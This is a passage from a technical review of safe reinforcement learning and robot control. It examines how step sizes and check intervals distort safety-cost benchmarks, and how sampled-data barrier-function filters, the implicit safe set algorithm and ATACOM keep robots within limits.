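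None of these definitions contains a time in seconds. The Safety Gym paper measures episodes, costs and budgets in steps, but doesn't specify how long a step lasts or how many physics steps it contains. MuJoCo reads its timestep from a model file, and Safety Gym loads a separate file for each robot, so two robots in the same suite can have different physics timesteps. The paper also doesn't specify whether the cost reflects every physics step in a decision or only the last. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* adds up the costs from 1,000 calls of the step function, one cost per call, but doesn't show which physics steps each cost reflects.

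The same budget can therefore allow different amounts of violation time within one benchmark. Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks use the standard MuJoCo robots, for which Park and colleagues listed decision intervals from 8 to 50 ms. If the safety versions keep those intervals, a budget of 25 units allows 0.2 s of speeding per episode for the robot with the shortest interval and 1.25 s for the robot with the longest.

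### The same path at different decision intervals

A point robot that drives at 1 m/s through the centre of a hazard 0.2 m across spends 0.2 s inside it. At T = 20 ms, the robot makes ten decisions in that time and collects 10 units of cost. At T = 2 ms, it collects 100 units for the same path.

Crossing a hazard of width w at speed v with time step T adds about w/(vT) units to the recorded cost. The depth-based cost also grows as the step shrinks. If depth is the distance to the nearest edge of the hazard, the recorded depths for one crossing add up to 0.5 m with a 20 ms step and 5 m with a 2 ms step.

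| Decision interval T | Cost units per crossing | Units × T | Sum of depths | Greatest recorded depth | Crossings allowed by a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 100 | 0.2 s | 5 m | 99 mm | 0.25 |
| 20 ms | 10 | 0.2 s | 0.5 m | 90 mm | 2.5 |
| 100 ms | 2 | 0.2 s | 0.1 m | 50 mm | 12.5 |

The table assumes that the centre of the hazard lies midway between two checks. This is the worst case for the maximum depth, whose true value is 100 mm. The recorded maximum can be too small by up to vT/2, or 10 mm at T = 20 ms. As T shrinks, the recorded maximum approaches the true value, but the sum of depths grows without limit.

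Multiplying the cost by T corrects for the step size by converting a number of decisions into a time in violation. To set a budget d, a user can choose a permitted time D in seconds and compute d = D/T. A limit of 0.5 s per episode gives 25 units at 20 ms and 250 units at 2 ms. Benchmarks should also report maximum depth, because time in violation doesn't distinguish 0.2 s spent 1 mm inside a forbidden area from 0.2 s spent 100 mm inside it.

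The effect of changing T also depends on whether the user keeps the episode's duration or its number of decisions. An episode of 1,000 decisions lasts 20 s at T = 20 ms. If the user switches to 2 ms and keeps the 20 s, the episode has 10,000 decisions, and an agent that drives exactly as before accumulates ten times the cost. If the user keeps the 1,000 decisions, the episode lasts only 2 s. The budget is still 2.5% of the decisions, but the robot has a tenth of the time to reach its goal and meets fewer hazards on the way.

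Ray and colleagues also recommend the *cost rate*, which avoids part of this problem. It is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of decisions. When each cost is 0 or 1, it estimates the fraction of time in violation, which is 1% for one hazard crossing in 20 s at either interval. They acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses too, since a training run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

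Their rule still ranks any agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward. A change in T alone can therefore move an agent from the upper group to the lower. Some published results are very close to the budget. In Ji and colleagues' tables, one method averages 25.23 units on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to obey a speed limit, exceeding the budget by less than a quarter of a decision per episode. The same method averages 24.94 on a button-pressing task and passes.

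The effect of discounting also depends on T. Many training methods give later costs less weight by multiplying them by a factor γ for each decision that passes. Ji and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. This horizon of 100 decisions lasts 2 s at T = 20 ms but only 0.2 s at T = 2 ms. An agent with the shorter horizon gives almost no weight to a hazard that it will reach in one second. To keep the 2 s horizon at T = 2 ms, the user has to increase γ to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

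These conversions all compare the same motion measured in different ways. Agents trained at different intervals also move differently, because a shorter interval lets an agent react sooner and can make learning harder. To isolate the effect of the measurement, researchers can record one trajectory at the physics rate and compute the cost twice, once from every state and once from every tenth state.

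### Constraint values in safe-control-gym

The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) makes more of this visible. It contains two simplified drones and a cart that balances a pole, and it lets engineers compare learned agents with classical controllers. The user sets the physics and control frequencies separately. In a test of computing speed, the physics ran at 1,000 Hz, a step of 1 ms.

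The limits have the same form as the constraint function g(x), extended to the control input u:

c(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every control step i.

The sign of a constraint function shows whether the system exceeds a limit, and its value shows by how much. Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time in violation, which is easier to compare across step sizes than a total cost.

The definition still covers only the control steps, however small the physics steps are. One check per control step can be enough for a limit on the input, because a zero-order hold keeps u constant until the next decision, but the state can violate its limit between checks. Yuan and colleagues also ran one of the model-based controllers at a lower control frequency to save computing time. If the benchmark evaluates the limits once per control step, it checks that controller less often than the others, which makes the comparison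 slightly uneven.

### Contacts that cost nothing

Hazard crossings at short intervals make the cost too large. Short contacts make it too small if the code evaluates the cost only after the last physics step of each decision. As with the stiff wall earlier, a check every 20 ms misses six out of ten contacts that last 8 ms. If a robot makes three such contacts with pillars in an episode, each at a random time, all three go unrecorded in about 22% of episodes (0.6³).

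Multiplying by T cannot restore a contact that falls between checks, but the average over many episodes is still correct. The code records 40% of contacts and counts each as 20 ms, so the average is 8 ms per contact, which is the true duration. The error appears in statements about single episodes, especially that an agent never touched anything. A zero-violation result, such as that of the implicit safe set algorithm in the next section, therefore depends more on the check interval than an average cost does.

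The type of contact cost affects whether a check can detect a contact that has already ended. If a vase stays where the robot pushed it, a displacement cost can still reveal the contact at the next check. A pillar doesn't move, so there is no displacement to measure.

A more general repair is to evaluate the cost after every physics step and keep the largest value until the decision ends. With n physics steps per decision, the cost of decision k becomes

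c_k = max(c_(k,1), c_(k,2), …, c_(k,n)),

where c_(k,j) is the cost after physics step j. A contact that is present in even one of the n states now costs one unit. For a depth-based cost, the maximum also gives the greatest depth at the resolution of the physics step.

However, taking the maximum overstates the time in violation, because a decision that contains only 2 ms of contact counts in full. A violation that covers m physics states overlaps (m + n − 1)/n decisions on average. With n = 10, the 8 ms contact covers four states and counts as 1.3 units, or 26 ms, which is more than three times its actual duration. The hazard crossing covers 100 states and counts as 10.9 units instead of 10, which is 9% too high.

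To measure the time in violation, the code should instead take the mean of the n values. The 8 ms contact is then recorded as 0.4 units and the crossing as 10 units, both of which convert to the correct time. A benchmark can return both the mean, for a budget in seconds, and the maximum, to show whether a violation occurred and how deep it went. The extra checks take little computation for a circle on the floor, since each needs only the distance to the centre.

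### Brief and sustained violations

The total time in violation and the greatest depth don't show how violations are distributed over an episode. A robot that stays in a hazard for one second has the same total time in violation as one that crosses the edge ten times for 0.1 s each. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that the long stay is more harmful and teaches the agent less, since short crossings show it where the boundary lies.

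Their measure, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken run of decisions with a cost in each episode. They divide the length of this run by the number of decisions in the episode, take the largest ratio among the episodes that the agent collects between two updates, and average these largest ratios over a part of training. In the experiments, they averaged only the worst 10% of them, separately for the first, middle and last third of training.

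The clearest case comes from Circle2D, a small test environment of their own in which the most rewarding point lies inside a forbidden circle. At its highest difficulty, two methods had the same cost rate of 0.11. One was CPO, which limits the expected cost at each update, and the other was WCSAC, which concentrates on the costliest episodes. Their EMCC values differed considerably:

| Part of training | CPO | WCSAC |
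|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the last third of training, WCSAC's worst episodes contained an unbroken violation lasting half the episode on average. After training, the order reversed. CPO's final agent averaged 8.28 units of cost per episode, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01. EMCC therefore measures the risk taken during training and is a poor guide to the safety of the finished agent.

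A low EMCC does not establish safe behaviour either. On the same task and two easier versions, a method called TRPO-Lag had the lowest or nearly the lowest EMCC later in training because it drove straight through the forbidden area by the shortest route. On one version, its final agent had a total cost of 9 per episode. Nine consecutive violating steps in a 50-step episode give a ratio of 0.18, the same EMCC that Eckel and colleagues report for the last two thirds of training. They recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost, which for this agent is above the limit.

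The number of episodes per update also affects the comparison. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected at least ten episodes between updates, while the other methods collected only one, and the largest of ten ratios tends to exceed a single ratio. CPO's result is stronger for this reason, because its values were lower even with the larger sample. On Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, TRPO-Lag scored 0.58 in the last third and a method with one episode per update scored 0.21, but part of that gap could come from TRPO-Lag's larger sample.

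Eckel and colleagues don't discuss step size, but its effect follows from the definition. In the hazard crossing, the longest run is 10 decisions at T = 20 ms and 100 at 2 ms. Dividing by the episode length removes the difference if the episode lasts 20 s in both cases, since 10/1,000 and 100/10,000 are both 0.01. If the episode always has 1,000 decisions, the ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.1 when T drops to 2 ms. Multiplying the longest run by T gives 0.2 s in both cases, regardless of the episode length.

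Even when measured in seconds, the longest run depends on the check interval, because a single safe check ends it. Suppose the robot wobbles out of the hazard for 2 ms halfway through a long violation. Checks every 2 ms split the violation in two and halve the longest run, whereas checks every 20 ms miss the gap nine times out of ten. More frequent checks can therefore lower the measure as much as a more careful robot would. Researchers can avoid this by ignoring gaps shorter than a fixed time, such as 50 ms, whatever the check interval.

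### Comparing published results

Tasks with the same name can have different timing. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the published code for a safe reinforcement learning method, uses familiar Safety Gym task names but runs the tasks on another research group's version of the environment to speed up training. Comparisons within the project are fair because every method ran on the same version. To compare its costs with those in the original Safety Gym paper, readers need the decision interval and episode length of both versions.

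The benchmarks' maintainers may not standardise this soon. OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and expects no updates, according to the README copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*. Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium*, an index compiled in May 2025, dates the latest code change to that suite to 27 February 2025. Researchers who use either suite can make their results comparable by stating h, T, the check interval and the episode length in seconds alongside the cost.

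## Safety filters: a unicycle robot, a missed limit and the margin that restores it

A safety filter is meant to prevent violations, whereas a benchmark's cost records them after they happen. When the agent proposes an action that would break a limit, the filter sends the robot the closest action that would not. Most filters enforce a condition derived for continuous time, but the robot receives a new action only once per decision interval T.

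### The barrier condition

A *barrier function* b(x) is non-negative wherever the robot respects its limit, so its sign is opposite to that of the constraint function g(x). For a robot that approaches a wall, b can be the remaining distance. The filter enforces

db/dt ≥ −γb,

where γ, in units of 1/s, sets how fast the robot may use up that distance. With γ = 60 per second, a robot 10 mm from the wall may approach at 0.6 m/s, and a robot 1 mm away at only 0.06 m/s. If the condition holds at every instant, b stays above b(0)·e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. The condition also brings the robot back after a violation, because a negative b has to increase.

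At each decision, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal from those that satisfy the condition. For many robots, db/dt depends linearly on the action, so finding that action means solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers.

### The smallest failure

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, remark that it is easy to construct cases in which such a filter fails once the controller runs in discrete steps. The simplest is a robot whose velocity the agent sets directly. Suppose the agent always wants to drive at the wall faster than the filter allows. At sample k the filter then permits exactly the speed γb_k, and the zero-order hold keeps that speed for the whole interval. The robot covers γb_k·T, so

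b_(k+1) = (1 − γT)·b_k.

With γ = 60 per second and T = 10 ms, the factor is 0.4. A robot that starts 10 mm from the wall is 4 mm away at the next sample, then 1.6 mm, then 0.64 mm. At T = 20 ms the factor is −0.2. From the same starting point, the robot moves at 0.6 m/s for 20 ms, covers 12 mm and ends up 2 mm past the wall, which is only a limit in the code and can't physically stop it. The filter then moves it back to 0.4 mm on the safe side, and the next step takes it 0.08 mm past the wall again.

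The barrier condition held at every sample up to the crossing. It failed just after each sample, because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer to the wall while the actual speed stays the same. This also happens at T = 10 ms, but the next sample comes before the robot reaches the wall. The robot stays safe whenever γT ≤ 1, which for γ = 60 per second means an interval of at most 16.7 ms.

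A smaller physics step h does not help, because the robot moves at constant speed between decisions and even the crudest integrator computes that motion exactly. Reducing γ to 50 per second helps, and makes the filter act only slightly earlier. It starts to slow a robot moving at 1 m/s when the robot is 20 mm from the wall instead of 16.7 mm. A γ tuned at one control rate can be unsafe if the robot runs at a lower one.

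### The unicycle test

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a mismatch on a simulated *unicycle*, a robot that can drive along its heading and turn but can't move sideways. The robot had to avoid a fixed round obstacle, and the agent proposed only to drive forward at constant speed.

They measure danger with a *safety index* φ, which is positive when the state is unsafe, like g. In this test

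φ = (r + R)² − p²,

where r and R are the radii of the robot and the obstacle, and p is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the straight line along the robot's heading. A negative index means that the robot would clear the obstacle if it kept going straight. The filter looks for a turn that lowers φ.

The simulation was run twice, each time for 100 steps of 0.01 s. In one run, the filter computed its actions for the true step, and the index fell steadily until it was below zero. In the other, the filter computed its actions for a step of 0.00001 s, as if time were continuous, but the robot still held each action for 0.01 s. In that run, the index jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60.

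The cause is the curvature of φ. Over a short time T, the index changes by a term proportional to T and another roughly proportional to T². When the robot holds an action a thousand times longer than the filter assumed, the first term grows a thousandfold and the second a millionfold. The second term, which the filter could safely neglect over the shorter time, can then outweigh the improvement the filter computed.

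The two runs differ only in the filter's assumed step, so the result shows that this mismatch can make a filter fail. But the evidence is one plot from one set-up, and the mismatch is far larger than most engineers would allow by accident. There are no runs at intermediate values, so the result doesn't show how much mismatch the filter tolerates.

A positive index also does not show that a collision has occurred. The index can be positive while the robot is still far from the obstacle. It can even be positive when the obstacle is behind the robot, because the formula uses the whole line along the heading. The test also cannot detect a violation between samples, because the simulation moves the robot in straight jumps of 0.01 s and computes nothing in between.

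### A design rule for discrete steps

Using the right interval is not enough if the robot can reach a state from which no action is safe. Zhao and colleagues therefore also give rules for designing the index. For robots that avoid obstacles on a flat floor, it is

φ = σ + d_min − d − k·d′,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest permitted distance, and d′ is the rate at which d changes (negative during an approach). The constant σ is a safety margin. The constant k makes the index rise with the speed of approach, so the robot has to keep further away when it moves faster. In one unsafe state picked at random, an index based on distance alone left the robot with no action that would lower it. Adding the speed term created such actions.

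At every decision the filter requires

φ(next sample) ≤ max{φ(now) − η, 0}.

A safe robot must still be safe at the next sample, and an unsafe one must lower its index by at least η or reach zero. To ensure that a suitable action always exists, the rule sets two requirements:

σ > (fastest approach speed)·T,

(η₀/T + v_max)/k ≤ a.

Here v_max is the top speed and a is the acceleration available in either direction. The constant η₀ sets how quickly an unsafe robot has to recover. The actual η is η₀ times |cos α|, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle.

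For the cart from the first section, with v_max = 1 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and T = 20 ms, σ has to exceed 20 mm. If η₀ is negligible, k has to be at least 0.2 s. A cart approaching at full speed must keep 20 + 200 = 220 mm away, although it needs only 100 mm to stop, plus 42 mm for the late reaction. The rule is this cautious because the index grows in proportion to speed, whereas the stopping distance grows with its square, and a k large enough for the top speed also applies at every lower speed.

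The rule also limits the step size. For equal acceleration and braking, the limit is

v_max/(4T) − a/2 > (a + v_max·w)·(a/v_max + w)·T,

where w is the fastest rate at which α can change. With w = 2 rad/s, the cart's interval may be at most about 50 ms. In the proof, this inequality ensures that a fast robot can always turn safely. The turn matters when an unsafe robot circles the obstacle at a constant distance, because cos α is then zero and the rule no longer demands any improvement. An extra routine, the *convergence trigger*, makes the robot speed up or turn until it leaves the circle.

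The theorem covers any robot that meets these conditions, provided that acceleration and turning rate stay constant within each step and only one obstacle is close at a time. The last assumption fails in a crowded room. With two obstacles nearby, the robot can have no action that is safe for both, even if it has safe actions for each one separately.

### A guarantee about the simulator's own states

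The *implicit safe set algorithm* finds safe actions by trying them in the simulator, so it needs no equations of motion. Starting from the agent's proposed action, it searches the action space in several random directions, doubling its stride along each until it finds a safe action. Then it repeatedly halves the gap between the last unsafe action and the first safe one. Among the results, it picks the action closest to the proposal. For each trial, MuJoCo simulates one step and then returns to the stored state.

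The algorithm's guarantee therefore applies to the next state the simulator computes. When the same simulator also runs the test, the prediction is necessarily exact. On hardware, the filter's predictions include the simulator's errors. If the simulator understates the cart's braking distance by 10 mm, as it does with a 20 ms physics step, the filter allows the cart to start braking 10 mm too late. The guarantee also covers only the sampled states, and sampling more densely would require more simulation for each candidate action.

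Simulated time stops while the filter searches for an action. Without parallel computing, a search took an average of 76 ms for Safety Gym's point robot and 461 ms for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, both longer than the usual decision intervals. In one test, simulating candidate actions took up about 98% of the computation, so Zhao and colleagues suggest parallel computing or a faster learned model. A learned model would add its own prediction errors.

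The filtered agent had zero cost on all eight Safety Gym tasks tested, both during training and at the end. In these tasks, the point robot had to reach a goal or push a box past one or four hazards or pillars. Two standard methods for constrained learning violated the limits even with their cost budget set to zero. On the task with a single small hazard, one of them had 1.6 times the cost of an agent trained without constraints.

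The filtered agent earned 95% of the reward of the other safe methods, with a spread of ±9% over the eight tasks. On the hardest task, pushing a box among four large hazards, it earned 73% of the unconstrained agent's reward, about the same as the two constrained methods.

This result does not test the discrete-time design rule. In these experiments η was 0, and Zhao and colleagues credit the absence of violations to their continuous-time theorem, which assumes a time step approaching zero. In a separate experiment that used the convergence trigger and started the robot in unsafe states, the cost fell to zero within 100 steps in every task.

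Zero cost does not rule out brief violations between checks. The smallest hazards had a radius of 0.05 m, and a robot moving at 1 m/s and checked every 20 ms could clip the edge of one unnoticed, but only to a depth of about 1 mm. It is less certain that the checks caught every short contact with the pillars.

### Margins that cover the time between samples

Several theories give conditions under which the limit holds at all times, although the filter acts only at samples. They add a reserve to the barrier condition:

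db/dt ≥ −γb + ν at every sample.

Breeden and colleagues call ν the *controller margin*, which measures how much stricter the condition has become. The *physical margin* δ measures how much of the safe set the robot loses. It is the largest b at which the stricter condition prevents the robot from coming any closer. With a constant ν, δ = ν/γ.

#### Bounding how far the state can move

A common way to choose ν uses *Lipschitz constants*, which bound how much a function can change per unit of change in the state. Let S be the highest speed at which the state can change, so that the state moves by at most S·T between samples. Let l be the combined Lipschitz constant of the terms in the barrier condition. The condition can then shift by at most l·S·T before the next decision, and

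ν = l·S·T

is a sufficient reserve. For the robot that drives at the wall, l equals γ. With a top speed of 1 m/s and T = 20 ms, the controller margin is 1.2 m/s and the physical margin is 20 mm, which is the distance the robot can cover in one interval. At T = 10 ms the formula still reserves 10 mm, although the filter needed no reserve there.

An older version of this margin grows exponentially with T. In a test by Breeden and colleagues, a unicycle robot had to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. At T = 0.1 s, the older formula gave a controller margin of 1.3 × 10⁵⁰. The linear formula above gave 570, still so large that the robot turned away from its target. Both margins are mathematically valid, but neither filter is useful at that time step.

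Part of the excess comes from taking the worst case over the entire safe set. A *local* margin uses the worst case among only the states the robot can reach before the next sample. This margin is smaller, but the filter has to find the worst reachable state again at every decision.

#### Bounding the second derivative

Breeden and colleagues' best margin uses the curvature of b over time. Write b′ for db/dt, and let M be the largest rate at which b′ can fall. At a time s after sample k, with s between 0 and T,

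b(t_k + s) ≥ b_k + s·b′_k − Ms²/2.

Suppose the filter requires, for some constant c between 0 and 1,

b′_k ≥ −(c/T)·b_k + MT/2.

Inserting this into the first inequality gives

b(t_k + s) ≥ (1 − cs/T)·b_k + (M/2)·s·(T − s).

If b_k ≥ 0, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the limit holds throughout the interval. The controller margin is MT/2, and the physical margin is MT²/(2c). Halving T cuts the lost space to a quarter, whereas with the Lipschitz margin it cuts the lost space only to half.

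For the robot at the wall, b′ is constant between decisions, so M is zero and no reserve remains. With c = 1, the condition becomes b′ ≥ −b/T, which is the ordinary barrier condition with γT = 1, the limit found above.

The accelerating cart needs a little more. Let b be its spare room, meaning the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance v²/2a. If the cart applies an acceleration u, then b′ = −v(1 + u/a), and M = 2a. With c = 1, the physical margin is aT², or 2 mm at T = 20 ms. The filter permits full acceleration at speed v only if

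b ≥ 2vT + aT²,

which is the late-reaction formula from the first section. So the cart needs 42 mm of spare room to accelerate fully at 1 m/s. To coast it needs 22 mm, and to brake fully only 2 mm. A fixed margin of 42 mm would keep the cart that far from the wall in every case, but under this filter it can stop about 2 mm away.

The stricter condition can leave the quadratic program with no solution. If the cart accelerates fully with exactly 42 mm to spare, it has no spare room at the next sample, and no available action satisfies the condition, even though full braking would still stop the cart at the wall. Breeden and colleagues prove that a solution always exists if the robot can increase b fast enough everywhere in the safe set and T is short enough. The cart does not meet this requirement because full braking only keeps its spare room constant.

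In the unicycle simulations, cutting the time step T from 0.1 s to 0.01 s reduced the smallest possible physical margin from 0.54 to 0.054 units with the linear formula, and from 0.013 to 0.00013 units with the second-derivative formula. At T = 0.1 s, only the filters with the second-derivative margin let the robot through a corridor 0.3 units wide, while the others made it stop. The second-derivative margin had a similar advantage for a simulated spacecraft that had to turn without pointing an instrument at the sun.

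The price is a bound on the second derivative, which has to hold for every permitted action and which an impact can violate.

#### Predicting the next sample

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, replace the derivative with a prediction. Their filter computes what b will be at the next sample and requires, in the simplest form,

b_(k+1) ≥ (1 − c)·b_k + δ,

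again with c between 0 and 1. The value at the next sample is then at least δ. If G is the steepest slope of b and S the highest speed of the state, b can differ from its value at the next sample by at most G·S·T during the interval. A reserve of **δ ≥ G·S·T** therefore keeps b non-negative at all times.

This form helps when the agent controls the robot through forces. If b is the cart's distance to the wall, db/dt is the negative of its speed. A force does not change the speed instantly, so it does not appear in the ordinary barrier condition, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Over a whole interval, the force does change the distance. A prediction made with one step of explicit Euler misses this effect, but Tan and colleagues show that a Runge-Kutta method of sufficient order includes it. The same approach handles limits that depend directly on the action, such as a limit on speed times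 turning rate that keeps a vehicle from rolling over on a slope.

The predictor can also be a simulator such as MuJoCo, which simulates many actions in parallel. Unlike the implicit safe set algorithm, this method accounts for the simulator's error by adding m to δ if the predicted b can be wrong by up to m. For a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, the integration error shrinks with T⁵, so halving T divides it by 32. That formula assumes the equations of motion are correct. If the simulator's friction or contact stiffness is wrong, the user has to estimate m by other means.

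The published example simulates an object with an initial speed of 2 and an acceleration limit of 10. The object must stay below a position of 10 and receives a new command every 0.1 s. The formula requires a margin of at least 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, but the simulation used 0.01. Tan and colleagues report that the filter still kept the object safe, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test the guarantee. The result also suggests that the formula's bound is loose. The first section's formula for the largest hidden excursion, aT²/8, gives 0.0125 for this object. If every sampled position is at least 0.0125 below 10, the object can't cross 10 between samples.

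#### Accepting small violations

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, question whether guaranteeing safety between samples is worth the drawbacks. The constants in Lipschitz margins are hard to estimate, and overestimating them restricts the robot's motion more than necessary. Reducing the margin requires very high control rates, which can excite vibrations that the model leaves out. They argue that at such rates, violations between samples may be too small to matter or even to detect.

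Their filter predicts the next sample with an approximate model and adds no margin. They prove *practical safety*, meaning that for any distance, however small, the sampled states stay within that distance of the safe set if the control rate is high enough. The theorem does not give the required rate. One of its requirements, applied to the robot at the wall, is again γT ≤ 1.

Their simulations varied the sample period systematically, unlike the unicycle test. They ran a single pendulum at 11 sample periods from 0.05 to 0.5 s and a double pendulum at 11 from 0.01 to 0.1 s, starting from hundreds of states or more. The greatest distance from the safe set shrank once the sample period was short enough.

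The argument that violations between samples hardly matter is convincing for smooth motion towards a line on the floor, but weaker for obstacles so thin that the robot could pass through them between two samples.

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how large the violation can become. They treat the hold as a disturbance. The controller acts on the state at the last sample, which differs from the present state by at most S·T. *Input-to-state safety* is the property that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded violation. Let K be the rate at which the controller's output changes with the state, and A the strongest effect of the action on db/dt. With the linear condition used here, their result gives a violation of at most

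K·A·S·T/γ.

For the robot at the wall, K = γ and A = 1, so the bound is again the distance covered in one interval, 20 mm at T = 20 ms. At a top speed of 1 m/s, the robot actually overshoots the limit by at most 3.3 mm, which happens when it is 16.7 mm away at a sample and then covers 20 mm.

Adding a term to the controller that always pushes the robot away from the boundary keeps it in the original safe set, provided the push is strong enough and T is short enough. The theorem omits the required T because the expression for it contains five constants that are "difficult to find in practice". In a simulated cruise control that started exactly at the safe following distance, the original controller violated the limit at every sampling rate, while the adjusted controller stayed within it even at slow rates. In another series that started inside the safe set, slow sampling caused violations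 despite the adjustment.

Their alternative is to update the action only when the barrier condition is about to fail. This does not require knowing the constants, but something has to monitor the condition between updates, so the guarantee depends on the interval between checks instead of the interval between decisions.

### How the margins compare

For the robot at the wall, with a top speed of 1 m/s and T = 20 ms, the theories give the following values:

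| Approach | Reserve or largest violation | Robot at the wall | What the user has to know | Holds between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit safe set algorithm | σ > (approach speed)·T | 20 mm | Limits on speed, acceleration and turning; a simulator | Not proved |
| Lipschitz margin | l·S·T/γ | 20 mm | Lipschitz constants, highest speed of the state | Yes |
| Second-derivative margin | MT²/(2c) | 0 mm | Bound on the second derivative of b | Yes |
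| Zero-order barrier function | G·S·T, plus model error | 20 mm | Steepest slope of b, highest speed, a predictor | Yes |
| Approximate discrete-time model | Shrinks with T, no explicit size | 0 mm | An approximate model, a high enough rate | No |
| Input-to-state safety | Violation up to K·A·S·T/γ | 20 mm | Properties of the controller and the robot | Yes, for an enlarged safe set |

All four approaches give 20 mm because each assumes that the robot might move straight toward the limit at top speed for the whole interval. Input-to-state safety gives this distance as the size of a possible violation, while the other three keep the robot that far from the limit.

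Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use the same product of slope, speed and interval differently, to mark the layer of states from which the robot could cross the boundary in one step. Their method tunes the safety index until it finds a safe action for each state in a dense sample of this layer. The samples also need a small reserve to cover the states between them.

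If a user can bound the second derivative, the second-derivative margin is the best choice for smooth motion because it loses the least space while still covering the time between samples. It also gives a value for the "sufficiently fast" control rate that the barrier guarantees in the first section require. With c = 1 and a permitted loss of space δ, the margin requires T ≤ √(2δ/M), which is about 45 ms for the cart and a loss of 10 mm.

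### Tests on hardware

The five groups' evidence for these margins comes from simulation, mostly with the same equations of motion in the filter and the test. A real robot is also subject to sensor noise, a delay before each action takes effect, and forces that the model leaves out.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) includes hardware experiments. Its filter is for robots moving among obstacles that may hide other moving objects. At each decision, the filter predicts the robot's path over a short horizon and enforces the limits at a finite number of points along it. The proof assumes that the limits hold along the whole predicted path, but the paper acknowledges that the implemented filter "does not exclude intersample violations". The spacing of these points is a check interval separate from the decision interval. A successful hardware run shows that the complete system worked at the chosen settings,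 but does not measure how much either interval affected the result.

*Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) addresses computing time instead. It compiles neural-network barrier functions into fast code and measures how long one filter step takes. The measurement leaves out sensing, communication and actuation, so it gives only a lower limit on the decision interval that a real robot could achieve. The closed-loop tests use sampled-data simulations rather than a physical robot.

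An experiment to isolate the effect of sampling would run one filter with a fixed γ on one robot at several control rates and record the distance to the limit with a faster sensor. For the robot at the wall, with γ = 60 per second and direct control of velocity, crossings should begin when the control rate drops below 60 Hz. If they begin at a higher rate, delays or model errors are shortening the interval that the filter can tolerate between updates.

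## Moving along a constraint surface: the drift left by each step

The safety filters in the previous section correct an action after the agent has proposed it. ATACOM (*Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold*) instead changes what the agent's actions do. Far from a limit, an action moves the robot as usual, but at the limit the same action can only slide the robot along it. A learning agent can therefore try actions at random, and the controller does only matrix algebra at each step instead of solving an optimisation problem.

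*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Its guarantee assumes that the robot's command changes continuously. A robot that receives velocity commands moves in a straight line during each decision interval T, so it leaves the constraint surface wherever that surface curves.

### Turning a limit into a surface

ATACOM first adds a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0 to the constraint function, which turns the inequality g(x) ≤ 0 into an equation:

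g(x) + μ = 0.

The slack μ is the room the robot has left before it reaches the limit. Suppose a robot on a floor must stay inside a circle of radius r, so that g is its distance from the centre minus r. If μ is plotted as height above the floor, the points that satisfy the equation form a cone with its tip above the centre and its rim on the circle. This cone is the *constraint manifold*. As long as the robot's position and slack stay on the cone, the robot is inside the circle, because μ is never negative there.

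The controller therefore has to move the pair (x, μ) only in directions that lie along the surface, which together form its *tangent space*. It treats the slack as something it can steer, with

μ′ = α(μ)·u_μ.

Here u_μ is a virtual command that no motor receives, and α is a function that is zero at μ = 0 and increases with μ. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly the slack can change, and in continuous time the slack never reaches zero.

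### The three terms of the controller

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give the current form of the controller and its theory. They write c = g(x) + μ for the deviation from the surface. For a robot that obeys x′ = f(x) + G(x)·u_s, where u_s is the command sent to the motors, the deviation changes at the rate

c′ = ψ + J·(u_s, u_μ).

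The *drift* ψ is the change that would occur with no command at all, and J describes how strongly each command changes c. The controller then computes

**(u_s, u_μ) = −J†ψ − λJ†c + B·u.**

The symbol J† denotes the pseudo-inverse of J, which converts a desired change in c into the smallest command that produces it.

- *Drift compensation*, −J†ψ, cancels motion that the agent did not ask for, such as an obstacle coming closer.
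- *Contraction*, −λJ†c, pulls the robot back when it has left the surface. The gain λ, in units of 1/s, sets how fast.
- The *tangential action*, B·u, carries out the agent's action u. The columns of B are directions that leave c unchanged, so JB = 0.

Inserting the controller into the equation for c′ cancels the first and third terms and leaves c′ = −λc, so the deviation shrinks as e^(−λt). This gives the core of the continuous-time theorem, that a robot that starts on the surface stays on it whatever the agent does, and one that starts close enough approaches it.

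The theorem applies only when the constraint functions are smooth, the robot is at no more limits at once than it has independent commands, and the motors can deliver the command the formula gives. For a robot on a floor with two velocity commands, the second condition allows at most two active limits.

A learning agent's actions jump from one decision to the next, so Liu and colleagues extend the proof to actions that stay constant between jumps. In their proof, only the agent's action u stays constant, while J and B change continuously with the robot's position. But on a digital controller, the zero-order hold also keeps J, B and the resulting command u_s constant during each time step.

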